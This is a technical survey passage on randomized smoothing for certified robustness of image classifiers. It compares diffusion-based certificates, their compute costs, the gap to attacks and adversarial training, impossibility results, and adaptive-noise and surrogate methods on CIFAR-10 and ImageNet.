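On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used 64 × 64 pixel images because they found no class-conditional diffusion model for 256 × 256. They certified 512 images with only 1,000 noisy copies of each. With so few copies, no certified radius can exceed 2.46σ, or 0.62 at σ = 0.25, so the larger radii require σ = 0.5 or more.

| Method | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
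|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise | 37.3 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples | 37.4 | 27.9 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| One-step denoising, ResNet-50 | 37.5 | 30.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| DensePure, ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| APNDC | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |

APNDC leads by 7 to 11 points at every radius, with a tenth as many copies as the other methods. But those methods are weaker here than on full-size images. No earlier work had published classifiers for 64 × 64 images, so Chen and colleagues trained the ResNet-50s themselves. For the two denoising methods, they shrank each image to 64 × 64 and enlarged it before classifying it. Carlini and colleagues had certified 71.1% at radius 0.5 with a much larger classifier on full-size images. It is an open question whether a diffusion classifier would keep its lead over a classifier of that size.

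### The cost of a certificate

A denoiser followed by a classifier needs one diffusion call per noisy copy, while a diffusion classifier needs one per copy for every combination of class and noise level. Chen and colleagues put the total for one CIFAR-10 image at 10⁸ calls with T′ = 100 and 10⁹ with T′ = 1000. Both totals are ten times too high for their settings, since 10,000 copies × 100 levels × 10 classes is 10⁷. Their figure for DensePure, 4 × 10⁸, is also ten times too high, since 100,000 copies with 400 calls each is 4 × 10⁷. Since both are too high by the same factor, their conclusion that APNDC with T′ = 100 needs a quarter as many calls as DensePure still holds.

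Even the corrected totals are large. One-step denoising with 100,000 copies needs 10⁵ calls, while APNDC needs 10⁷ at T′ = 100 and 10⁸ at T′ = 1000. At the 825 copies per second that Carlini and colleagues measured, 10⁸ calls would take about 34 hours for one 32 × 32 image.

Two techniques reduce the computation. In one, the program uses the same noisy images x_t for every class. Some noise patterns make an image harder to reconstruct whatever the label, and with shared noise this difficulty cancels when the program compares two classes. With this change, the diffusion classifier kept its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images using only eight noise levels. For APNDC, going from 1,000 levels to 100 lowered certified accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 points. Sharing the noise across levels as well did not help.

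The other technique, sift-and-refine, reduces the computation needed for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It first computes the errors for all classes at a few noise levels and drops every class whose error exceeds the smallest one by more than a threshold. It then evaluates only the remaining classes at more levels. The decision to drop a class depends only on the noisy copy, so the procedure counts as part of the base classifier and the certificate stays valid.

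Chen and colleagues estimate that one ImageNet image takes 10⁸ calls and 3 × 10⁶ seconds on a single graphics card without sifting, and about 10⁵ seconds (28 hours) with it. That is thirty times faster, although they also claim a reduction by a factor of 1,000. At one noise level, 512 images would still take more than a year and a half on one card. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation restricts real-world use and that the benefits are primarily theoretical.

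## What limits the certified radius

A certified radius can be small because the smoothed classifier g changes its answer nearby. It can also be small because the proof uses only p_A, so the radius must hold even for the worst base classifier f with that value. The noise may also hide the features that separate the classes, so that no classifier of noisy images could reach a high p_A. Attacks help tell these causes apart, because the true radius lies between the certified radius and the distance to the nearest adversarial example found so far.

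### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

Cohen and colleagues' attack showed that even a perfect proof could not have doubled the radius for 53% of their certified ImageNet images.

Salman and colleagues tested how much computation a strong attack on the smoothed classifier g takes. Their 2019 attack estimates the gradient of g by averaging over noisy copies of the input. With one copy per step, it did worse than an ordinary attack on the base classifier f. It grew stronger up to 128 copies and then stopped improving. They also tried an attack that doesn't use the network's gradient. It needs only the average of f times the noise, the slope formula from the radius proof. This attack was weak, probably because its estimates vary too much.

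The same ResNet-110 was trained on CIFAR-10 in two ways, with noise alone and with adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier. The adversarially trained model's certified accuracy was higher than the noise-trained model's accuracy under attack. The table gives the resulting limits on accuracy in per cent, with the best noise level at each radius.

| Training | Bound on robust accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
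|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Lower (certified) | 43 | 22 | 13 |
| Noise | Upper (attack) | below 58 | below 38 | below 29 |
| Adversarial examples | Lower (certified) | 58 | 38 | 29 |

A perfect proof would have raised the noise-trained classifier's certified accuracy at r = 0.5 by less than 15 points, while retraining the network raised it by 15. Much of the shortfall in 2019 therefore came from real adversarial examples.

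Nobody can evaluate g exactly, so an attacker also needs statistics to show that an attack worked. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) runs the certification procedure at the adversarial point and uses the resulting radius as the strength of the attack. This radius also tightens the upper bound on the true radius of x. If an adversarial point lies 0.8 from x and has a certified radius of 0.2 for the wrong label, then some points 0.6 from x also get the wrong label, so the true radius of x is at most 0.6.

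Attackers can use the defender's certificates to find adversarial examples in fewer steps. A search can skip the certified ball around x and the ball around every later point that still has the right label. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes such an attack. The certificates remain true because the adversarial examples lie outside the certified balls.

### Measuring f with a second kind of noise

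The certified radius assumes the worst base classifier for a given p_A, which is a half-space, but a trained network may look nothing like one. If p_A is 0.6, the half-space's boundary lies only 0.25σ from x. In high dimensions, about 40% of the noisy copies with noise of below-median norm then fall on the wrong side. If a defender measures that the base classifier f labels nearly all of those copies correctly, f cannot be this half-space, and the certified radius can grow.

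*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds a certificate from two probabilities. The method estimates p_A under the usual noise and q_A under a different noise, for example the same noise cut off at a maximum length. It then looks for the f that matches both probabilities and has the lowest average under the usual noise centred at x + δ. This minimization has one Lagrange multiplier for each probability, and a program finds both multipliers by binary search.

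If the second noise distribution covers exactly the region that f assigns to one class, the certified radius of a two-class classifier equals its true radius. Nobody knows that region for a neural network. A more practical theorem assumes that f makes no mistakes on noise up to a certain length, chosen so that a fixed share of the Gaussian noise falls within it. For a large enough dimension d, the certified radius is then at least 0.02σ√d. This formula gives 1.1σ for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) and 7.8σ for ImageNet (d = 150,528).

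The theorem requires a particular kind of smoothing noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise has nearly constant length, which on ImageNet is 388σ, give or take 0.7σ. Li and colleagues use a distribution with the same average squared length but a much wider spread of lengths, so more of the copies are only mildly noisy.

Sampling weakens the result. Even if all N copies under the second noise get the right label, q_A is known only to be at least α^(1/N), and this small uncertainty quickly suppresses the radius's growth with √d. Li and colleagues split 100,000 copies evenly between the two kinds of noise. For classifiers trained on noise, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 47.0% to 48.4% at radius 0.5 and from 13.7% to 18.7% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 41.3% to 42.7% and from 4.1% to 6.4% at the same radii.

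Both sides of this comparison used the special noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the usual proof did as well or slightly better, so double sampling did not raise the best certified accuracy. They suggest that training methods designed for their certificate could change this. Other researchers have used the gradient of g as the extra information, but Li and colleagues found that it helped only marginally and required many samples.

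### Assuming that f is smooth

The half-space classifier also jumps from 0 to 1 at its boundary, which a soft classifier with a limited slope cannot do. Delattre and colleagues assume that each output of f changes by at most L per unit of distance. Under that assumption, g_A is steepest when f's output for class A is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 1/L. The slope of g_A is then L times the probability that a noisy copy of the input lands on the ramp.

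The assumption helps when the ramp is wide compared with the noise. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the steepest slope at p_A = ½ falls from 3.32 to 2.81, which would lengthen a radius by about 18%. With σ = 0.25 it falls only from 1.60 to 1.53. The benefit also disappears as p_A approaches 1.

A certificate needs a proven value of L, and nobody has a useful one for ordinary networks. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but for a ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.5 the product is about 10 billion. Delattre and colleagues searched near the test images and found a steepest slope of 19, though the search may have missed steeper places. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the product was 6 and the steepest slope found was 4.8. With L = 6 and σ = 0.25, the slope limit falls by only 2%.

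Delattre and colleagues estimated radii for a LiResNet on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, using values of L found by search. These estimates came closer to the accuracy under attack than the standard certificates did, which suggests that smoothness explains part of the gap. The attack was not aimed at the smoothed classifier, so they expect the accuracy under attack to be slightly too high.

### The noise ceiling

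Whatever the denoiser does, f(z) = F(D(z)) depends on the noisy image z and on nothing else. The best function of z returns the class that is most probable given z. Statisticians call it the Bayes classifier, and its unavoidable error rate the Bayes error. Averaged over images and noise, the probability that f gives to the right class can therefore never exceed

E[max over y of p(y|z)],

which is 1 minus the Bayes error of the noisy images. A denoiser can make z easier for F to read but cannot raise this ceiling. The ceiling applies to the average over images. A classifier that always answers "cat" has p_A = 1 on every cat, and it pays for this on the dogs.

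Take two equally common classes and one feature. The feature has an average of −0.3 in one class and 0.3 in the other, with a Gaussian spread of 0.05 in each. On clean data the best classifier is practically always right. After adding noise, the spread is √(0.05² + σ²), so the ceiling is

Φ(0.3/√(0.05² + σ²)),

which is 0.88 at σ = 0.25, 0.72 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 1.0.

In this example, more noise lowers p_A but does not shrink the radius. An image with the value 0.3 has p_A = Φ(0.3/σ), so R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = 0.3 at every noise level. The boundary is straight and lies 0.3 from the image, so the adversarial examples beyond it set the limit. A lower p_A only means that a program needs more samples to distinguish it from ½.

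Noise does harm when it hides the reliable evidence and leaves only less reliable evidence. For example, the data could have a second feature with class averages of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which alone gives the right class 84% of the time. The best classifier of noisy data weights each feature by its class average divided by (standard deviation² + σ²). This classifier is linear, so its certified radii are exact.

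| σ | Ceiling on the average p_A | Accuracy of g, r = 0 | Certified, r = 0.25 | Certified, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 99.2% | 88.2% | 48.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 92.5% | 84.0% | 70.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 88.1% | 81.3% | 72.5% |

At σ = 1.0 the first feature is nearly useless, so g makes mistakes that a classifier of clean data would avoid. The same noise gives the best result at r = 0.5, because a perturbation of that size can reverse the first feature anyway. Real classifiers show the same trade-off, with light noise better at small radii and heavy noise better at large ones.

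Nobody knows the ceiling for photographs, because it depends on their true distribution. But a classifier's average p_A limits its certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, a ViT correctly labeled 54.0% of individual noisy copies after the best denoising that Carlini and colleagues tried. A radius of 1.0 requires p_A ≥ 0.84, so at most 0.54/0.84 = 64% of the images could have been certified at that radius.

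Part of the limit applies to every classifier. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that requiring the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of each input raises the minimum possible error above the ordinary Bayes error. Where the neighbourhoods of two inputs from different classes overlap, no classifier can give the correct answer throughout both. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) explains how to calculate this minimum error, starting from the data distribution blurred over the neighbourhood.

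### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

The longest change that an ℓ∞ limit of e allows moves all d values by e and has an ℓ2 length of e√d. An ℓ2 certificate of that radius therefore covers the whole ℓ∞ neighbourhood. For 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the required radius is

(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74,

and for 4/255 on ImageNet at 224 × 224 it is (4/255) × √150528 ≈ 6.1.

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2/255. Salman and colleagues used this conversion in 2019 to certify 68.2% of test images, more than the best earlier ℓ∞ certificates. At radius 1.75, which covers 8/255, their best classifiers certified 25%. On ImageNet, covering 4/255 takes a radius of 6.1, which is out of reach at every noise level in common use. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white. With p_A = 0.99, σ would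 have to be 2.6.

Converting an ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ one wastes much of it, because the ℓ2 ball also contains changes that concentrate the whole perturbation in a few pixels. An adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, described below, kept 91.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 2/255 but only 73.7% under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, although the two neighbourhoods extend almost equally far from the image in ℓ2 distance.

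### Impossibility results and their premises

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a large family of noises that treat every pixel independently and alike, the largest certifiable radius in any ℓp norm with p above 2 shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the input dimension. For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as the simple conversion from ℓ2 with Gaussian noise, so no other noise in the family can improve on that rate. Among generalised Gaussian noises, the ordinary Gaussian is the best up to a constant factor.

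Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that if noise from any distribution protects every possible base classifier within an ℓp radius e, its variance must grow at least in proportion to d^(1 − 2/p)·e² for 99% of the pixels. For ℓ∞, this is d·e². Because pixel values have a fixed range, they conclude that as d grows, the noise eventually dominates the image and the smoothed classifier g becomes trivial.

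In 2021, Wu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the certified ℓ2 radius, which *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates for any continuous noise that is symmetric around zero. The certified radius is below 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds roughly a share p_A of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ whatever the dimension d.

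The noise required for an ℓ∞ certificate grows with the dimension d, but it need not make the image unrecognizable, because larger images also tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues prove this for images that differ only in resolution. Any smoothed classifier for small images can be adapted to images with twice the width and height by first averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so the large classifier can use twice the noise and give the same answers at twice the ℓ2 radius.

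Doubling the resolution doubles both the ℓ2 radius R and √d, so the ℓ∞ radius R/√d stays the same. An ℓ∞ certificate of 4/255 is therefore no harder to get on 224 × 224 images than on their 32 × 32 thumbnails. On the thumbnails, it requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.87. Classifying noisy thumbnails into 1,000 classes is still hard.

Some published results are stronger than they seem. Chen and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet images at 64 × 64 with a radius of 1.0. If the small images are 4 × 4 block averages of 256 × 256 ones, the same classifier certifies 32.8% of the large images at radius 4.0, which corresponds to 2.3/255 in ℓ∞. On full-size images, DensePure certified 25.8% at radius 3.0.

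The impossibility results thus rule out noise that stays small as the dimension grows. They leave open how much noise a good classifier of large photographs can tolerate. They also apply only to proofs that hold for every base classifier, so they don't cover double sampling, which measures more about f.

### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a network during training and teaches it to label the resulting adversarial examples correctly, but it gives no proof of robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the current state of the method. The researchers train classifiers on millions of images from a diffusion model and also push the classifiers' internal features towards those of a frozen diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best network reached 72.0% accuracy under AutoAttack,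 a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 71.3% for the same architecture in 2025. Its accuracy on clean images was 95.1%.

The table lists their best results in each test next to the certified accuracies from this and earlier sections, in per cent. The results in each row come from different classifiers.

| Test | ℓ2 radius needed | Certified | Adversarially trained, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
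| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 0.5 | 70.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 0.43 | 70.7 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 1.74 | 25 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 2.0 | 2.0 | 42.2 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 3.04 | 25.8 (at 3.0) | 67.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 6.09 | 0 for σ up to 1.0 | 56.4 |

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, certified accuracy comes within three points of the accuracy that Huang and colleagues' networks keep under attack. But they trained those networks against ℓ∞ attacks, and the best network in *VanillaBench* reaches 87.3% in the same test. Under ℓ∞ limits, certified accuracy is far below accuracy under attack. Some of that gap comes from converting the ℓ2 guarantee to ℓ∞, since the proof has to cover the entire ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball.

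Adversarially trained networks also need much less compute at inference, because they process each image in a single pass. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often need a lot of compute at inference or do worse under attack than adversarially trained models. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness at inference, so it does not show how smoothed classifiers would do under the same attacks.

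### Counting only valid images

A noisy copy x + σε usually isn't a valid image, because some of its values lie below 0 or above 1. Clipping them is harmless but doesn't enlarge the radius, because the clipping counts as part of f. An alternative is to draw only valid noisy images, and Khilji and colleagues work out how this affects the certificate.

The set of images with all values between 0 and 1 is convex, so the usual radius formula still holds when votes are counted only among noisy copies in that set. Adding noise repeatedly until a copy lands in the set would take impractically long, but a program can draw each value separately from a normal distribution truncated to [0, 1].

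A second certificate gives a larger radius when the retained noise has a smaller variance. It uses an upper bound on the variance in every direction and at every position of the bell curve. At fixed vote shares, the radius is inversely proportional to the square root of this bound. Values cut off at 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/12, so at σ = 1.0 the radius would be √12 ≈ 3.5 times as large as the same formula gives for ordinary noise.

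Cut-off noise would change the vote shares. With ordinary noise at σ = 1.0, changing a pixel from black to white moves its average noisy value by 1, a full standard deviation. With cut-off noise, the same change moves the average by only 0.08, or 0.28 standard deviations. The evidence in each pixel shrinks by about the same factor of 3.5, so the noise ceiling drops and most of the gain may disappear.

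Their experiments on images used other filters. One kept only the noisy copies in two parallel bands, a set that is not convex but has a provably small variance. At σ = 0.25, they correctly certified the following numbers of the 2,000 images in CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10:

| Method | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, certificate from the variance | 892 | 381 |
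| Filtered, certificate that divides by all copies | 725 | 0 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

The variance certificate recovered much of what the filter cost, but plain smoothing was still better.

The other filter, from AuditVotes, kept about half of the copies on CIFAR-10. Putting the vote shares among the kept copies into the usual formula gives 60.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. But a valid certificate for the same filtered classifier gives 32.0%, and smoothing without the filter gives 39.2%. Khilji and colleagues attacked 128 images and confirmed 12 label changes at 86% to 99% of the reported radius. When they tuned the confidence threshold on separate data, the best choice was no filter.

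## Later certificates with varying noise or fewer samples

Light noise works better at small radii and heavy noise at large ones, but a defender who uses one noise level σ has to choose it before seeing any image. Sun and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 test images at several noise levels and found that the σ giving the largest radius differs widely from image to image. The radius theorem, however, does not allow a defender to choose σ separately for each image.

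### Why σ cannot simply follow the input

The theorem compares the votes at x with the votes at x + δ under noise of the same strength σ. If a rule picks σ from the image, an attacker who changes the image may also change σ. The votes at x and x + δ then use different noise strengths, which the proof does not cover.

In high dimensions, even a tiny change in σ between inputs can invalidate the usual certificate. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of 13.86, give or take 0.18, while noise with σ = 0.26 has a length of about 14.41. If a base classifier answers A within a distance of 14.13 from x and B everywhere else, A gets 94% of the votes at σ = 0.25 and 7% at σ = 0.26. The usual formula certifies a radius of 0.39 at x with σ = 0.25, but the answer changes at the nearest point where the rule for choosing σ picks 0.26, however close that point is.

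*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) cites a 2022 proof by Súkeník and colleagues that choosing the noise level σ freely for each image gives no valid certificate. Strictly limiting how fast σ may vary between images restores the certificate but leaves little of the benefit. Other methods store every image they certify and reuse its σ for later images nearby, so their results depend on which images came before and they cannot process images in parallel.

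### Several noise levels in a cascade

Jeong and Shin keep a separate smoothed classifier for each noise level, all sharing one diffusion model that can denoise at any level. Their method starts with the heaviest noise, σ = 1.0, and returns a class if it wins more than half of the votes. Otherwise it tries σ = 0.5 and then σ = 0.25, and it abstains if no level produces a majority. Each vote share belongs to a classifier with a fixed σ, so the strong law applies to each level separately.

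Suppose the cascade stops at level k with answer A. An attacker can lower A's share at that level to one half. Alternatively, the attacker can lift another class above one half at a heavier level, where the cascade would then stop early with the wrong answer. The certified radius is the shortest distance at which the strong law permits either:

R = min( σ_k·Φ⁻¹(p_A at level k), min over j, c of σ_j·Φ⁻¹(1 − p_c at level j) )

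Here j runs over the heavier levels and c over the classes other than A, since a majority for A at a heavier level still gives the answer A.

For example, suppose class A gets 40% of the votes and the runner-up 30% at σ = 1.0, and they get 45% and 20% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, A gets 99%, so the cascade stops there. The input must move at least 0.58 to lower A to one half at σ = 0.25. To raise the runner-up to one half, it must move at least 0.52 at σ = 1.0 or 0.42 at σ = 0.5. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances, 0.42, compared with 0.58 for the σ = 0.25 classifier alone.

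Jeong and Shin also give a valid version of "use whichever σ has the largest radius". Each class's score is the largest value of σΦ⁻¹(p) over all noise levels. None of these values changes by more than the distance the input moves, so the score doesn't either. Half the gap between the top two scores is therefore a certified radius. In the example the scores are 0.58 and −0.42, which gives a radius of 0.50. However, this method has to sample at every level for every image, while the cascade often stops early. On CIFAR-10 the cascade took only about 1.5 times as long as ordinary smoothing.

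The cascade moves an image to a lighter noise level only when no class has a majority at the heavier one, so it cannot recover from a confident mistake. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the ordinary smoothed classifier failed on 51.4% of the test images. No class had a majority on 43.8%, and a wrong class did on 7.6%. Adding the lighter levels cut total failures to 19.5%, but wrong majorities rose to 14.5%. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tuned the diffusion model to be less confident when it is wrong. Whenever two noisy copies of a training image get the same wrong label, training pushes the prediction for one of them away from that label.

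On ImageNet, with a medium-sized classifier and 10,000 noisy copies, the cascade with the fine-tuned denoiser certified 72.5% at radius 0 and 14.1% at radius 2.0, compared with 30.6% and 12.6% for a fixed σ of 1.0. Lighter fixed noise certified more at the radii in between. At radius 0.5, a fixed σ of 0.25 certified 61.4% and the cascade 44.0%. At radius 1.0, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 38.6% and the cascade 27.5%. The cascade helps a defender who needs one classifier for all radii, but a well-chosen fixed σ can certify more when only one radius matters.

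### Certifying the choice of noise

Sun and colleagues object that the cascade takes the heaviest noise that yields a majority, although a lighter one often has the larger radius. Their method, Dual Randomized Smoothing, trains a network to predict the best σ for each image. The theorem behind it is simple. If the predicted σ is the same everywhere within a distance R_σ of x, then every point in that ball faces the same noise, and the usual proof works inside the ball. With R_c as the usual certified radius at that σ, the answer cannot change within

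R = min(R_σ, R_c).

The certificate also requires a proof that the predicted σ stays constant. Choosing among 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 is a three-class classification problem, so Sun and colleagues smooth the predictor too, with a fixed noise of 1.0. The program first takes a vote on the noise level and certifies the result, then adds noise of the chosen strength and certifies the label. If 0.5 wins 90% of the first vote, R_σ is 1.28. If the label then wins 99% of the vote at σ = 0.5, R_c is 1.16. The final radius is the smaller of the two, 1.16. If 0.5 had won only 70% of the first vote, the final radius would have been 0.52.

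Both steps rely on sampling, so their error probabilities add up, and Sun and colleagues allot α/2 to each. With 100,000 copies and a measured share of 0.99 at σ = 1.0, this shrinks the radius only from 2.2900 to 2.2877. The proofs are computer-checked in the Lean language.

To train the predictor, Sun and colleagues certify every training image at each candidate σ with 100 noisy copies. Image 1 might have radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, and image 2 radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Choosing the wrong σ would reduce the radius by 1.6 for image 1 but only 0.1 for image 2. The training targets therefore give each σ a weight proportional to exp(radius), so the best σ gets 71% of the weight for image 1 and 36% for image 2. On ImageNet, this preparation took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

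The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, from experiments by Sun and colleagues with 10,000 copies per certification. The rows with fixed noise use the diffusion model and classifier of Carlini and colleagues, without fine-tuning.

| Classifier | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
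| Cascade, denoiser fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, classifier fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over the cascade of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. A fixed σ of 0.5 does better than their dual method at all three radii, even without fine-tuning. At radius 2.0 the dual method does worse than the cascade, probably because it has to certify the noise choice at that radius as well as the label.

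A wider choice of noise levels can lower certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, without fine-tuning, choosing between 0.25 and 0.5 gave 48.4% at radius 0.5. Adding 1.0 lowered this to 41.3%, and adding 0.75 as well lowered it to 35.0%. But the sets that included 1.0 certified some images beyond radius 1.5, where the two-level set certified none. The dual method took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing and 20.2 for the cascade.

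### Guided denoising as many private steps

Each sample in ordinary smoothing is one copy of the image with added noise of standard deviation σ. Two copies with independent noise of standard deviation √2·σ contain the same information about the image, because averaging them gives one copy with noise of standard deviation σ. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) splits this information among many noisier copies, spread over the steps of a diffusion model.

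Their program starts from pure noise, as if generating a new picture. At each step the network estimates a clean image x̂, and the program moves this estimate a fraction s of the way towards the real input x:

x̂ ← (1 − s)·x̂ + s·x

It then mixes the result with the current noisy image and adds fresh noise, as the reverse process always does. The input enters only through the term s·x, which the fresh noise partly hides.

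The proof uses Gaussian differential privacy, a form of the theory behind PixelDP. If a change in the input moves the average result by μ standard deviations of the noise, the step has privacy level μ. Ordinary smoothing has μ = ‖δ‖/σ, and the bound from the Neyman–Pearson argument becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − μ). For several steps the squares add up, even when a later step depends on the results of earlier ones. In step t, a change of size r_i in colour value i moves the average by s·a_t·r_i, where a_t = √ᾱ_(t−1)·β_t/(1 − ᾱ_t) is the weight of the estimate x̂ in the mixture. With noise of standard deviation σ_t,i, the steps together reveal no more than ordinary smoothing as long as

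Σ_t s²·a_t²/σ_t,i² ≤ 1/σ².

The usual radius formula then holds for every input, with the same σ.

The network sets how much noise each value gets at each step, so the total a value will use is not known in advance. The program therefore keeps a running total for each value and stops using the input x there once the next step would exceed the budget. With σ = 2.0 the budget is 0.25. If every step used 0.02, x could guide the first 12 steps, and the rest would run without it.

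The printed algorithm sets the initial budget to 1/σ, although the proof requires 1/σ². The two values are equal at σ = 1.0, but at σ = 2.0 the printed budget is twice what the proof allows. If the experiments used the printed version, their results above σ = 1.0 correspond to less noise than stated.

Those experiments used 250 ImageNet images, 20 denoising steps, and the diffusion model and classifier from Carlini and colleagues. Certified accuracy is given as a percentage at radius r = 0.

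| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, 5 votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Guided denoising, 5 votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |

At σ = 1.5 the guided method certified 21 more images than one-step denoising but only three more than DensePure, a difference well within chance. Shpilevskiy and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off. When the guided method reaches its computation limit, its image contains less noise than the one-step method has to remove, but the network has guessed some of the content, so a blurry dog may have become a detailed cat. The trade-off helps only under heavy noise. People use noise that heavy to certify large radii, and accuracy at r = 0 does not show whether the method certifies them.

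### What it costs to certify all of ImageNet

Nearly all published ImageNet figures come from 100 to 1,000 images, because certifying the full set of 50,000 takes so long. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, put the total at more than 1,500 GPU-hours for the original procedure with a ResNet-50 and 100,000 noisy copies per image. Certification takes much longer with a diffusion denoiser. Zhang and colleagues measured 564 seconds per image for 10,000 copies, and at that rate one GPU would need about 7,800 hours, or nearly 11 months, to certify the full set at a single noise level.

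Some methods use fewer samples without weakening the guarantee, either by stopping as soon as the estimate of p_A is good enough or by assigning fewer samples to easy images. Park and colleagues reimplemented one method of each kind on CIFAR-10, and the two used 7,281 and 5,883 samples on average instead of 10,000. Each certificate still holds for its own image, except with the chosen error probability. Methods proposed in 2026 save more samples but give weaker guarantees.

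### A learned estimate of the radius

Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. They collect the votes for every training image by ordinary sampling, then train the surrogate to reproduce them, so a new image needs only one call to the surrogate.

A prediction is not a lower bound, so they measure how much the surrogate tends to overstate. They take held-out images, compute a proper lower bound on p_A for each by sampling, and subtract it from the surrogate's prediction q_A. With 999 such images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the safety margin m is the 950th smallest of these differences. For a new image the certified radius is

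R = σΦ⁻¹(q_A − m).

If q_A = 0.95, m = 0.05 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32. This technique, called conformal calibration, limits the share of future images whose p_A is overstated, provided they come from the same source as the held-out ones. The guarantee holds on average over images, so it doesn't cover any particular image, and the failures may all fall in one difficult class.

The main experiments permitted a failure rate of 25%, which is 250 times the usual α of 0.001. When Park and colleagues gave the sampling methods the same 25%, the surrogate certified nearly as many images at r = 0 as they did, 70.3% compared with 70.9% on CIFAR-10 and 27.4% compared with 28.0% on Tiny ImageNet, a small-image version of ImageNet. The preparation becomes worthwhile only after 50,000 to 100,000 images, so it suits a service that certifies images continuously but not a researcher with a test set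 of 10,000.

This certificate does not by itself provide a working defence. The calibration covers clean images from the usual source, and the certificate covers the smoothed classifier g around each of them. An attacker submits an altered image, to which the calibration no longer applies, and the surrogate is an ordinary network that the attacker may have fooled.

### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a proxy that adds noise to the input once, runs the classifier on the result and approves the input if the class probability exceeds a threshold λ. A false approval is an approved input whose label an attacker has changed. The method sets λ so that, on average over clean images, the probability of a false approval is at most 5%, however an attacker alters each image within distance r.

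To set λ they run the full sampling certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Only images that fail this certificate can lead to a false approval, so the program counts how often the proxy approves those. An attacker could raise that rate, but the proxy's decision depends on a noisy copy, so the strong law limits the increase. The rate measured on clean images has to stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

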